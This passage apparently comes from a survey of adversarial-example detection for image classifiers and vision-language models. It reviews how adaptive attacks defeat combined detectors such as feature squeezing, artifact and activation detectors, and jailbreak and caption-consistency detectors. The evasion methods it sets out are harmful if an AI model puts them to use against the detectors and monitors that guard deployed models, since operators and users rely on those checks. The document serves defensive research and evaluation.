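Most of the recall figures so far were measured against static attackers. An adaptive attacker looks for a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. If an operator runs two detectors under the OR rule, the picture has to get past both. At unchanged thresholds, the pair is therefore at least as hard to fool as whichever detector is harder to fool alone, but how much harder is an open question. Researchers measure the added difficulty by the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, or by how much larger the perturbation has to be.

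The AND rule, which VoteAlign uses, helps the attacker instead, because getting past either test is enough.

### Squeezers combined with squeezers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. Their attacker knew the classifier and every defence in full. One test covered an early version of feature squeezing that combined rounding with 2 × 2 median smoothing. They drew 100 test pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on every picture they kept.

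These are the average L2 sizes of the perturbations:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

An L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, an L2 distance of 0.601 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about three levels out of 255, which is hard to see. The CIFAR-10 adversarial examples also had an average squeezing score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original pictures, so they were less suspicious than the originals by that measure.

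On CIFAR-10, the combination oddly took a smaller perturbation to defeat (0.601) than rounding alone (0.945). A picture that gets past the combined detector has almost the same class probabilities before and after rounding, so it will usually fool the classifier on the rounded copy too. The perturbation needed against rounding alone therefore can't be much above 0.601. The attack on rounding probably missed better solutions, and other measurements of "necessary" distortion could be too high for the same reason.

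Xu and colleagues replied by running the same attack on their newer MNIST detector. Its threshold was 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 used in the earlier test.

| Success rate of the adaptive attack on MNIST | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed squeezers, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed squeezers, changes capped at 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
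| Random squeezing, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random squeezing, attacker prepared for it, no limit | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The random version varies the cut-off between black and white around 0.5, so the attacker doesn't know exactly what the squeezer will do.

The cap on perturbations makes the largest difference, and Xu and colleagues justify it well. Without a cap, an attacker can turn a 3 into something that no longer looks like a 3, and many of the successful examples were suspicious or unrecognisable. But the 1% success rate is probably an underestimate, because Xu and colleagues applied the cap by trimming perturbations that the attack had found without one. An attacker who knew about the cap would have searched within it from the start.

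Randomness gave less protection once the attacker prepared for it. Untargeted success rose from 17% to 46.5%, and attacks targeting the least likely class succeeded slightly more often than against the fixed squeezers. The average L2 perturbation for untargeted attacks also grew, from 2.80 to 3.63.

Xu and colleagues tested only MNIST, whose images are unusually well suited to rounding to black and white, and they used a different classifier from the earlier test. Sharma and Chen (*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, 2018) then found that existing attacks at stronger settings reached nearly 100% success against the joint detectors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

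### Three artifact-based detectors under the OR rule

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together. The first, by Gong and colleagues, is a network trained to tell clean pictures from adversarial ones by their pixels. The second, by Metzen and colleagues, does the same with the activations of the classifier's inner layers. The third is Feinman and colleagues' density measure. The system flagged a picture if any of the three did.

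On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took a perturbation with an average L2 norm of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more. But even the larger perturbation, if spread evenly over the picture, would shift each colour value by less than one level on the 0–255 scale.

To explain why the combination added so little, He and colleagues checked how often examples made to fool one detector also fooled the others:

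| Examples made to fool | Fooled the pixel detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

At least 92% of the examples that fooled either the pixel or the inner-layer detector also fooled the density detector, so adding the density detector to either one added almost nothing. But more than half of the examples made to fool the pixel detector failed against the inner-layer detector, so transfer can't fully explain why the combination was weak. An attacker who knows all the detectors doesn't need transfer, because they can design each example against all of them at once.

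Transfer matters more when the attacker knows about only one detector. If the attacker knows about the density detector, the inner-layer detector would still catch 82% of the examples. If the attacker instead knows about the inner-layer detector, the density detector would catch only 8%. A second detector can therefore be valuable if it stays secret and isn't much weaker than the first.

None of the three detectors compares the classifier's outputs on simplified copies of an input. He et al. tested combinations of squeezers and combinations of artifact-based detectors, but no combination of the two kinds. Their results make it doubtful that a mixed pair would withstand an attacker who knows both detectors, but they don't settle the question.

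### What a failed attack proves

Chen and colleagues reported a much better result for PACA, their 2021 detector that adds a pixel score to a confidence score. They took the C&W attack and modified it to avoid detection too:

| | Success rate | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original attack | 77.8% | 0.143 |
| ImageNet, modified attack | 7.0% | 0.159 |
| Caltech-256, original attack | 77.5% | 0.146 |
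| Caltech-256, modified attack | 8.9% | 0.160 |

The 7.0% success rate is a lower bound on how often the best possible attack would succeed, and the test doesn't rule out a rate as high as 70%. The rate may be low because the attack was weak, so it doesn't show that the detector is strong.

Chen and colleagues tried only one modified attack, and it appears to have been far from the strongest available. Even with no detector to evade, the original attack failed on more than a fifth of the pictures, whereas He and colleagues' attack, from the same family, succeeded on every MNIST picture. The modified attack also enlarged the perturbations by only about 10%, so a more determined attacker could have enlarged them much further. And because Chen and colleagues didn't attack the two streams separately, the test doesn't establish whether combining them made PACA any harder to fool.

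*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) shows how much such figures can change. It re-tested four detectors that had passed their designers' own tests. In the table, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the picture a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, doesn't flag it. The last two columns give the largest change allowed to any colour value.

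| Detector | What it examines | Original success rate | Re-test, 0.01 | Re-test, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot defence | Activations, for traces of planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Differences between two networks' answers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | Pixel statistics | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

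The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is closely related to squeezing. It compares the classifier's output with that of a second network, which first transforms the image. SPAM is the smaller steganalysis model that Liu and colleagues tested alongside SRM. Both kinds of evidence failed when an attacker targeted them, but Bryniarski and colleagues attacked each detector separately, never two at once.

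They attribute the earlier, lower figures to what they call "perturbation waste", in which an attack with two goals often keeps improving on one it has already met. For example, it may make a picture look far more normal than necessary and use up the allowed change before the classifier gives the wrong answer. The modified attack on PACA added its goals together in the way they criticise, so it may have had this problem, but they did not re-test PACA.

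Bryniarski and colleagues' result for pixel statistics also has a gap, because they tested their own version of Liu and colleagues' detector and left out SRM. Liu and colleagues had argued that attacks of this sort could not be applied directly to their detector because it isn't a neural network. Bryniarski and colleagues' version uses a small neural network to read the SPAM statistics. They omitted SRM because they considered its benefit over SPAM marginal, but in Liu and colleagues' own test, SRM caught far more C&W examples than SPAM did. SRM might therefore have resisted the attack somewhat better, though the fall in protection from 97% to about 1% gives little reason for optimism.

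### When fooling one test makes the other harder

A pair of detectors would be much stronger if any change that helped fool one made the other harder to fool. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* makes this argument for its noise test and its step count. Random noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary photograph, but a deliberate search can change it within a few steps. An attacker who moves a picture deeper into the wrong class to withstand noise also moves it further from every other class, so the search takes more steps.

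The paper's 2019 results show this trade-off. These are recalls on ImageNet against three versions of an adaptive PGD attack, at a 20% false positive rate:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a chosen class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Combined detector | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, the step-count test detected more of its adversarial examples. At the same false positive rate, feature squeezing detected 0.3% of PGD examples and no C&W examples when the attack was adapted to it.

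On CIFAR-10, the paper tested one detector of each kind at a 10% false positive rate, using attacks adapted to that detector alone. Feature squeezing caught 0.8% of PGD examples and 2.1% of C&W examples. A version of Feinman and colleagues' detector caught 9.0% of PGD examples and 0.9% of C&W examples. All four recalls were far below those against static attacks. They can't be added to get the recall of the pair, because the two detectors were tested on different images. The paper's own combined detector was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, with a lowest recall of 18.7%.

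*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested the combined detector under the original limits on perturbation and found that the advantage disappeared. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images on either dataset.

They had suspected the original test because its attack had to meet four goals at once, which is hard to do well. Also, two variants of the attack, whose success rates normally differ by a few percentage points, had succeeded on 8.5% and 32% of pictures. They traced this gap to a non-standard implementation of PGD.

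The 2019 paper took the attack's difficulty in passing both tests as a sign that passing one means failing the other. Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial pictures can pass both, often within the permitted distance, so the difficulty came largely from how the first attack searched.

### Do artifacts and squeezing conflict?

There is a reasonable case that running both helps. To get past squeezing, an adversarial example must still be misclassified after detail is removed, which seems to take a larger perturbation. In Sharma and Chen's tests on CIFAR-10, untargeted C&W succeeded against the joint detector 32% of the time at an average L2 of 0.27 and 96% of the time at 1.42. Larger perturbations are generally easier for an artifact-based detector to catch, as NSS's results on PGD showed. An attacker who made the perturbation large enough to get past squeezing might therefore expose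 it to the artifact-based detector.

This reasoning works best against an attacker who knows about the squeezers but not the artifact-based detector. If the attacker knows about both, a larger perturbation may leave no more evidence than a small one. When Bryniarski and colleagues tripled the permitted change in their attack on SPAM, the attack's success rate rose from 98.8% to 100%, so a larger perturbation doesn't inevitably give an attack away.

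Evading one detector may even help an attacker evade the other. Median smoothing removes isolated changes, so a perturbation that survives it is likely to be smooth over several neighbouring pixels. Pixel statistics mostly measure differences between neighbours, which a smooth perturbation barely alters. The Square attack, which shifts whole blocks of pixels, already evades both NSS and squeezing fairly well, though it wasn't designed to.

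Whether adding a detector that reads activations to squeezing helps probably depends on what the detector measures. Measuring variation under dropout adds little, because when an input lies deep inside the wrong class, the model's confident answer tends to stay stable under both dropout and squeezing. Measuring density is more promising against static attackers, since density still dropped when BIM pushed inputs well past the boundary. But the density detector was also the easiest of He and colleagues' three detectors to fool unintentionally.

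This evidence suggests that an attacker could probably evade both the artifact detector and feature squeezing with the same input. Combining the two would plausibly force the attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, as He and colleagues' combinations did. Testing this would require attacking both detectors at once and comparing the pair with each detector alone at the same total false positive rate.

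*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is the closest published design to a mixed pair. Its first layer is meant to catch large perturbations by measuring noise in the pixels. Its second layer, meant for small perturbations, redraws the image using both the image and the classifier's label, then checks whether the two versions match. If the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the redrawn sign looks like a speed limit sign and the layer flags the mismatch. Like squeezing, this layer checks the classifier's answer against the image, but it doesn't compare two answers.

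*MixDefense* tests only its second layer against an adaptive attack, in a case study on traffic signs. In the examples shown, the redrawn sign still followed the wrong label even when the attack tried to prevent it. The paper gives no success rate for attacks on the whole system. It argues that the first layer needs no adaptive test, because the system is safe if the last layer is. That may be logically sound, but it leaves the benefit of combining the layers unmeasured. The paper also relies on gradients being unable to pass from the second layer back through the classifier's label, and researchers had already got past similar barriers in other defences.

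### What would count as good evidence?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it. Any later change to the defence calls for a new attack. By this standard, adding a second detector creates a new defence, and earlier tests of each detector alone don't show how well the pair resists an adaptive attack. The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image, which is close to the strict score that *MEAD* later applied to detectors.

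Past failures justify the strictness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still bypassed all thirteen defences they examined, although most had already been tested against adaptive attacks. A common fault in those tests was reusing an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

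One of the thirteen defences, which trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples, kept some of its accuracy under attack. At a 5% false positive rate, Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy from 30% to 11% in one arrangement and from 55% to 37% in another. They think these figures are close to the truth because the defence and their attack are both simple, and because searching for longer from more starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Chen and colleagues report no such checks for their 7.0% figure.

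The same caution applies to Kalita and Singh's 2026 finding that movement in the last hidden layer reveals PGD better than changed answers do, because it comes from tests against a static attacker. An attacker who knew about that measurement could try to prevent that movement. Kaul and colleagues' proof about their prime-rounding detector, by contrast, doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers thought of trying. It guarantees a mismatch, but the mismatch may be too small to trigger an alarm.

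## Do the two approaches carry over to other networks and to models that answer in text?

A squeezing-based detector can be used with any network, as long as it can compare two of the network's answers. An operator who replaces the classifier can keep the squeezers and set a new threshold by running ordinary pictures through the new network. The method is harder to apply when the answers aren't lists of class probabilities.

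An activation-based detector can protect a model with any kind of output because it doesn't use the output, but it is trained on one particular network's activations. Another network may have a different number of units, and even in two networks of the same design, the same unit won't represent the same thing if the networks were trained separately.

### Moving a detector to another network

*GraphRectify*, published in October 2026, describes a way to keep most of an activation-based detector when the classifier changes. The detector takes activations from four depths of the network. At each depth, a small projection layer turns them into 128 numbers, called a node. A graph module mixes the four nodes, giving more weight to pairs that resemble each other, and a small classifier uses the result to detect adversarial examples.

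When a new network arrives, the graph module and the small classifier stay the same. Only the projections have to be new, along with a small correction network R. For each picture, the operator also runs the old network, and R uses the old node to adjust the new one:

corrected node = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number in the node can change by more than 0.1.

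The tests used CIFAR-10, house numbers and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs with fewer labels. The attacks tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. These are the average AUROCs:

| Change of network | Old detector, not adapted | New detector, trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 44.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 31.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
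| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 14.1% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| All three | 29.9% | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The first column probably understates how well direct reuse works. The attacks were designed to lower the detector's score, which can push the AUROC below 50% even if the detector still responds to ordinary attacks. For MobileNetV2, the old projections didn't fit the new network, so the test used random ones.

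Whether a transferred detector beats a new one depends on how much data the operator has. With 1% of the training pictures (420 for CIFAR-10), the new detector scored 78.9% and the transferred one 76.4%. With 5% or more, the transferred detector led on average, although on STL-10 it needed 25% to lead. Its largest lead was on house numbers, where it scored 93.8% against 81.9%.

At the default threshold, the transferred detector's accuracy was only 70.8%, so an operator would need to reset the threshold. The old network must also keep running alongside the new one, which reduces the benefit of replacing it. All the networks in the test were convolutional, so the results don't show whether a detector could move to a transformer, the design behind most current vision-language models.

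### Other kinds of input and output

The method in *NeuroTrace* (April 2026) carries over to other networks, but each network needs its own trained detector. The method records a run of the network as a graph, in which each sufficiently active unit or channel is a node and an edge connects two nodes if one feeds the other. The detector, a second network, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial.

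The paper applies activation reading to a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and to two malware classifiers, whose inputs are features of programs instead of pictures. Blurring and colour rounding have no obvious equivalent for such features, so reading activations is easier to extend to them than squeezing. The detectors separated clean from attacked programs perfectly, but each was tested only on the one attack it had trained on.

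On CIFAR-10, recall at a 1% false positive rate was between 89% and 99% when training and testing used the same attack. These attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255, so they should be fairly easy to detect.

A detector trained only on attacks that don't use the classifier's internals caught 93.3% of PGD examples without a false alarm. The percentages in this test fit a set of just 30 clean and 30 attacked pictures, in which case 93.3% means 28 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98%. Building a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per picture for this small network. (The paper also gives a figure of 15 to 25 milliseconds, but its discussion of practical use relies on the longer times.)

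Unlike an image classifier, which labels the whole image, a semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) set out to detect attacks on such networks in robots. They compare ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 as the basis for a detector, but they do not compare different kinds of detector or report recall for any attack.

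With FGSM changes of 0.02, 78% of pixels kept the right label and mean IoU fell from 1.00 to 0.48. With changes of 0.10, 49% of pixels kept the right label and mean IoU fell to 0.10. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both label maps assign to the class, divided by the number that either map assigns to it. Mean IoU is the average over all classes. It falls faster than the share of correct pixels because some classes disappear from the map altogether.

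The detector's own results are too limited to support a conclusion. In most of the first ten rounds of training, both versions had a validation accuracy of 0.7 and an average recall per class of 0.5. A detector that gave every picture the same answer would get these scores if two thirds of the pictures belonged to one class. The accuracies are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which would fit a validation set of three pictures.

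Squeezing could in principle work for segmentation, because a detector can compare the label maps of the original and squeezed images pixel by pixel. But an attack that erases a pedestrian might change only 1% of the labels, and blurring an ordinary street scene could easily change more than that along the edges of objects. The detector would probably have to compare the maps region by region or class by class. It would also first have to undo any squeezer that moves pixels, such as a rotation.

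### Reading the activations of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Its vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token, and a projection passes the tokens to a language model. An attack can jailbreak the model or make it describe something that isn't there.

SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026), uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, here 64 out of 32,768. It trains on ordinary data, and the detector then works in three steps:

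1. It compares 800 clean pictures with 100 adversarial ones and selects the 256 features that respond most strongly and widely to the attack.
2. For a new picture, it counts how many of these features are active in each image token and takes the average.
3. It raises an alarm if the average is higher than for 98% of a separate set of 100 clean pictures.

To test it on a new attack, the researchers chose the features with SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, and then used M-Attack, a stronger one from 2025. Each cell gives precision and then recall:

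| Layers | NIPS17 photographs | LLaVA photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vision layer | 100%, 91% | 98.0%, 98% | 97.6%, 83% |
| Projection | 92.1%, 35% | 96.6%, 58% | 96.7%, 30% |
| Early and later vision layers with projection | 100%, 99% | 98.0%, 99% | 97.8%, 90% |

Combining the layers raised recall by 1 to 8 percentage points over the early vision layer alone. The projection contributed to this gain, although it was a poor detector by itself. It had caught 95% of M-Attack examples on NIPS17 when M-Attack was also used to choose the features, so most of what it learned was specific to that attack. With all three layers combined, results on FOA-Attack, another 2025 attack, were within two percentage points of these.

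The sparse features don't explain the good results on new attacks, because a simpler detector without them had a recall of 88% to 100% in the same test. That detector compares activations at the same three layers with the average activations for clean and adversarial pictures.

The features helped more when the test pictures differed from those used for fitting. After being fitted on medical images, both detectors caught every FOA-Attack example among the NIPS17 photographs. But their precision implies that SAEgis also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean photographs, and the simpler detector about 78. Both thresholds were meant to flag 2% of clean images, so an operator who starts receiving a different kind of picture has to set the threshold again.

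SAEgis also depends on the model's design. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-VL and avoided the newer Qwen3-VL, which feeds visual information into several layers of the language model and so makes the signs of an attack harder to locate.

A detector that requires less computation uses only one direction in the space of activations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, compute this direction by subtracting the activations for clean inputs from those for jailbreak inputs and averaging the differences. The detector measures how far a new input lies along this direction. Its accuracy was 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. The threshold is the midpoint between the average clean and average adversarial scores, so it does not hold the false positive rate at a chosen level.

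### Comparing texts instead of probabilities

For models that answer in text, squeezing needs a new measure of distance, since two captions can describe the same scene in different words. *JailGuard* (2023) provides one by measuring how much the model's answers diverge when the input is altered. It has 18 ways of altering a text or picture, such as replacing words with synonyms or rotating the image.

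*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares captions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AdvJudge applies to class probabilities. A small language model turns each caption into a vector, and the detector computes the cosine similarity of every pair of captions. For each caption, it lists the similarities to all the captions, itself included, and divides them by their sum. The distance between two captions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their lists.

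In one of their examples, an attack makes LLaVA describe a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. Suppose two altered copies of the picture get captions about the dog, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the hydrant caption. The lists are (0.71, 0.14, 0.14) for the hydrant caption and (0.10, 0.48, 0.43) and (0.10, 0.43, 0.48) for the dog captions. The largest divergence, between the hydrant list and a dog list, is 1.11, while the divergence between the two dog lists is only 0.005.

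Now suppose there is no attack, and three captions describe the dog in different words, with similarities of 0.7. Every divergence is about 0.04. A classifier whose probabilities don't change under squeezing would score exactly 0, but text answers can differ somewhat even without an attack. The detector also raises an alarm if any pair of answers diverges too much. With 11 answers there are 55 pairs, and one crop that cuts off the dog could cause a false alarm.

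JailGuard needs an extra rule for jailbreaks. If the model refuses every version of an input, its answers are nearly identical and their divergence is too low to trigger detection. The extra rule flags these inputs anyway, including harmless requests that the model always refuses.

Kadvil and colleagues reduce both the cost and the false alarms by comparing captions only when a cheaper check finds something suspicious. The first check makes ten altered copies with crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and measures how far the vision encoder's output moves. They set its threshold to flag 5% of clean pictures. Only flagged pictures go on to the caption comparison, which is an AND rule. The tests used 1,000 photographs:

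| Model | Clean pictures flagged | Recall on MF-ii | Recall on MixAttack | Recall on M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Most of the missed examples were failed attacks that barely changed the caption.

The caption comparison cleared only another 0.5% to 1% of clean pictures, so most clean pictures that failed the first check also produced captions different enough to raise an alarm. The comparison is also slow, because writing and comparing the extra captions takes 18.2 seconds. Captioning a picture takes 1.8 seconds without protection and 1.9 with the first check. If 5% of clean pictures also need the caption comparison, the average rises to about 2.8 seconds.

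The choice of alterations matters as much for models that answer in text as it does for classifiers. M-Attack uses random crops while it computes the perturbation, so its examples tend to still work after cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues tried to repair attacked LLaVA captions using cropped copies alone, the similarity to human captions was 0.359, compared with 0.360 without a defence. Blurred copies alone raised it to 0.707.

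### Turning the caption back into a picture

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compares images instead of texts. It gives the model's caption to an image generator, then uses image encoders such as CLIP's to measure how similar the generated picture is to the original. If the model captions an adversarial photo of a dog as a fire hydrant, the generated picture will look nothing like the dog.

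They also adapted older detectors to captions and tested them on the same attacks. With half of the pictures clean, feature squeezing was only 51% to 65% accurate, JailGuard 79% to 89%, and the basic version of MirrorCheck 66% to 98%. Comparing captions can therefore detect these attacks, but the old squeezers did not work when simply moved to a captioning model.

MirrorCheck was weakest on MiniGPT-4, where JailGuard reached 85%. A caption leaves out most of a picture's content, so even a clean picture differs from its regenerated version. In tests of a randomised version of MirrorCheck with one encoder, MiniGPT-4's clean pictures had a similarity of about 0.65 to their regenerated versions and attacked ones 0.57, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. For UniDiffuser, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50.

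Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised recall minus the false positive rate, so these accuracies don't show how many false alarms an operator would get. The full process took about 15 seconds per picture, or 1.2 seconds with a faster setting of the generator. The randomised version detected over 98% of adaptive attacks when it used at least seven encoders, but that test started from only ten pictures.

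### Has anyone compared or joined the two sides?

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. The SAEgis tests include only other detectors that read the model's internals, and the MirrorCheck tests include none that read hidden activations as SAEgis does. *SALLIE* (2026), which itself reads hidden states, and Huang and colleagues both note that comparing responses takes extra computation. The single-direction detector took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA, 40 times faster than the best existing method.

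*VALD* combines a check inside the model with one on its answers, but both compare altered copies of the input. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) comes closer to combining the two approaches, although it protects CLIP, which doesn't write answers. Its detector measures how well a picture matches 70 general prompts. Some of its 43 features describe the responses to the original picture, including how far they are from those of clean pictures. Others measure how much the responses and the picture's encoding change after slight shifts, blurring or contrast adjustments.

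On CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks in both training and testing, the features from the unaltered picture detected 86.6% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the comparison between copies raised this to 92.9%, which removed almost half of the misses, but it also raised the time per picture from about 13 to 29 milliseconds.

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, PGD attacks that took the detector into account reduced the full detector's AUROC to 82.4%. The best of four detectors that measured only the position of the image's encoding had an AUROC of 74.1% against attacks designed for it.
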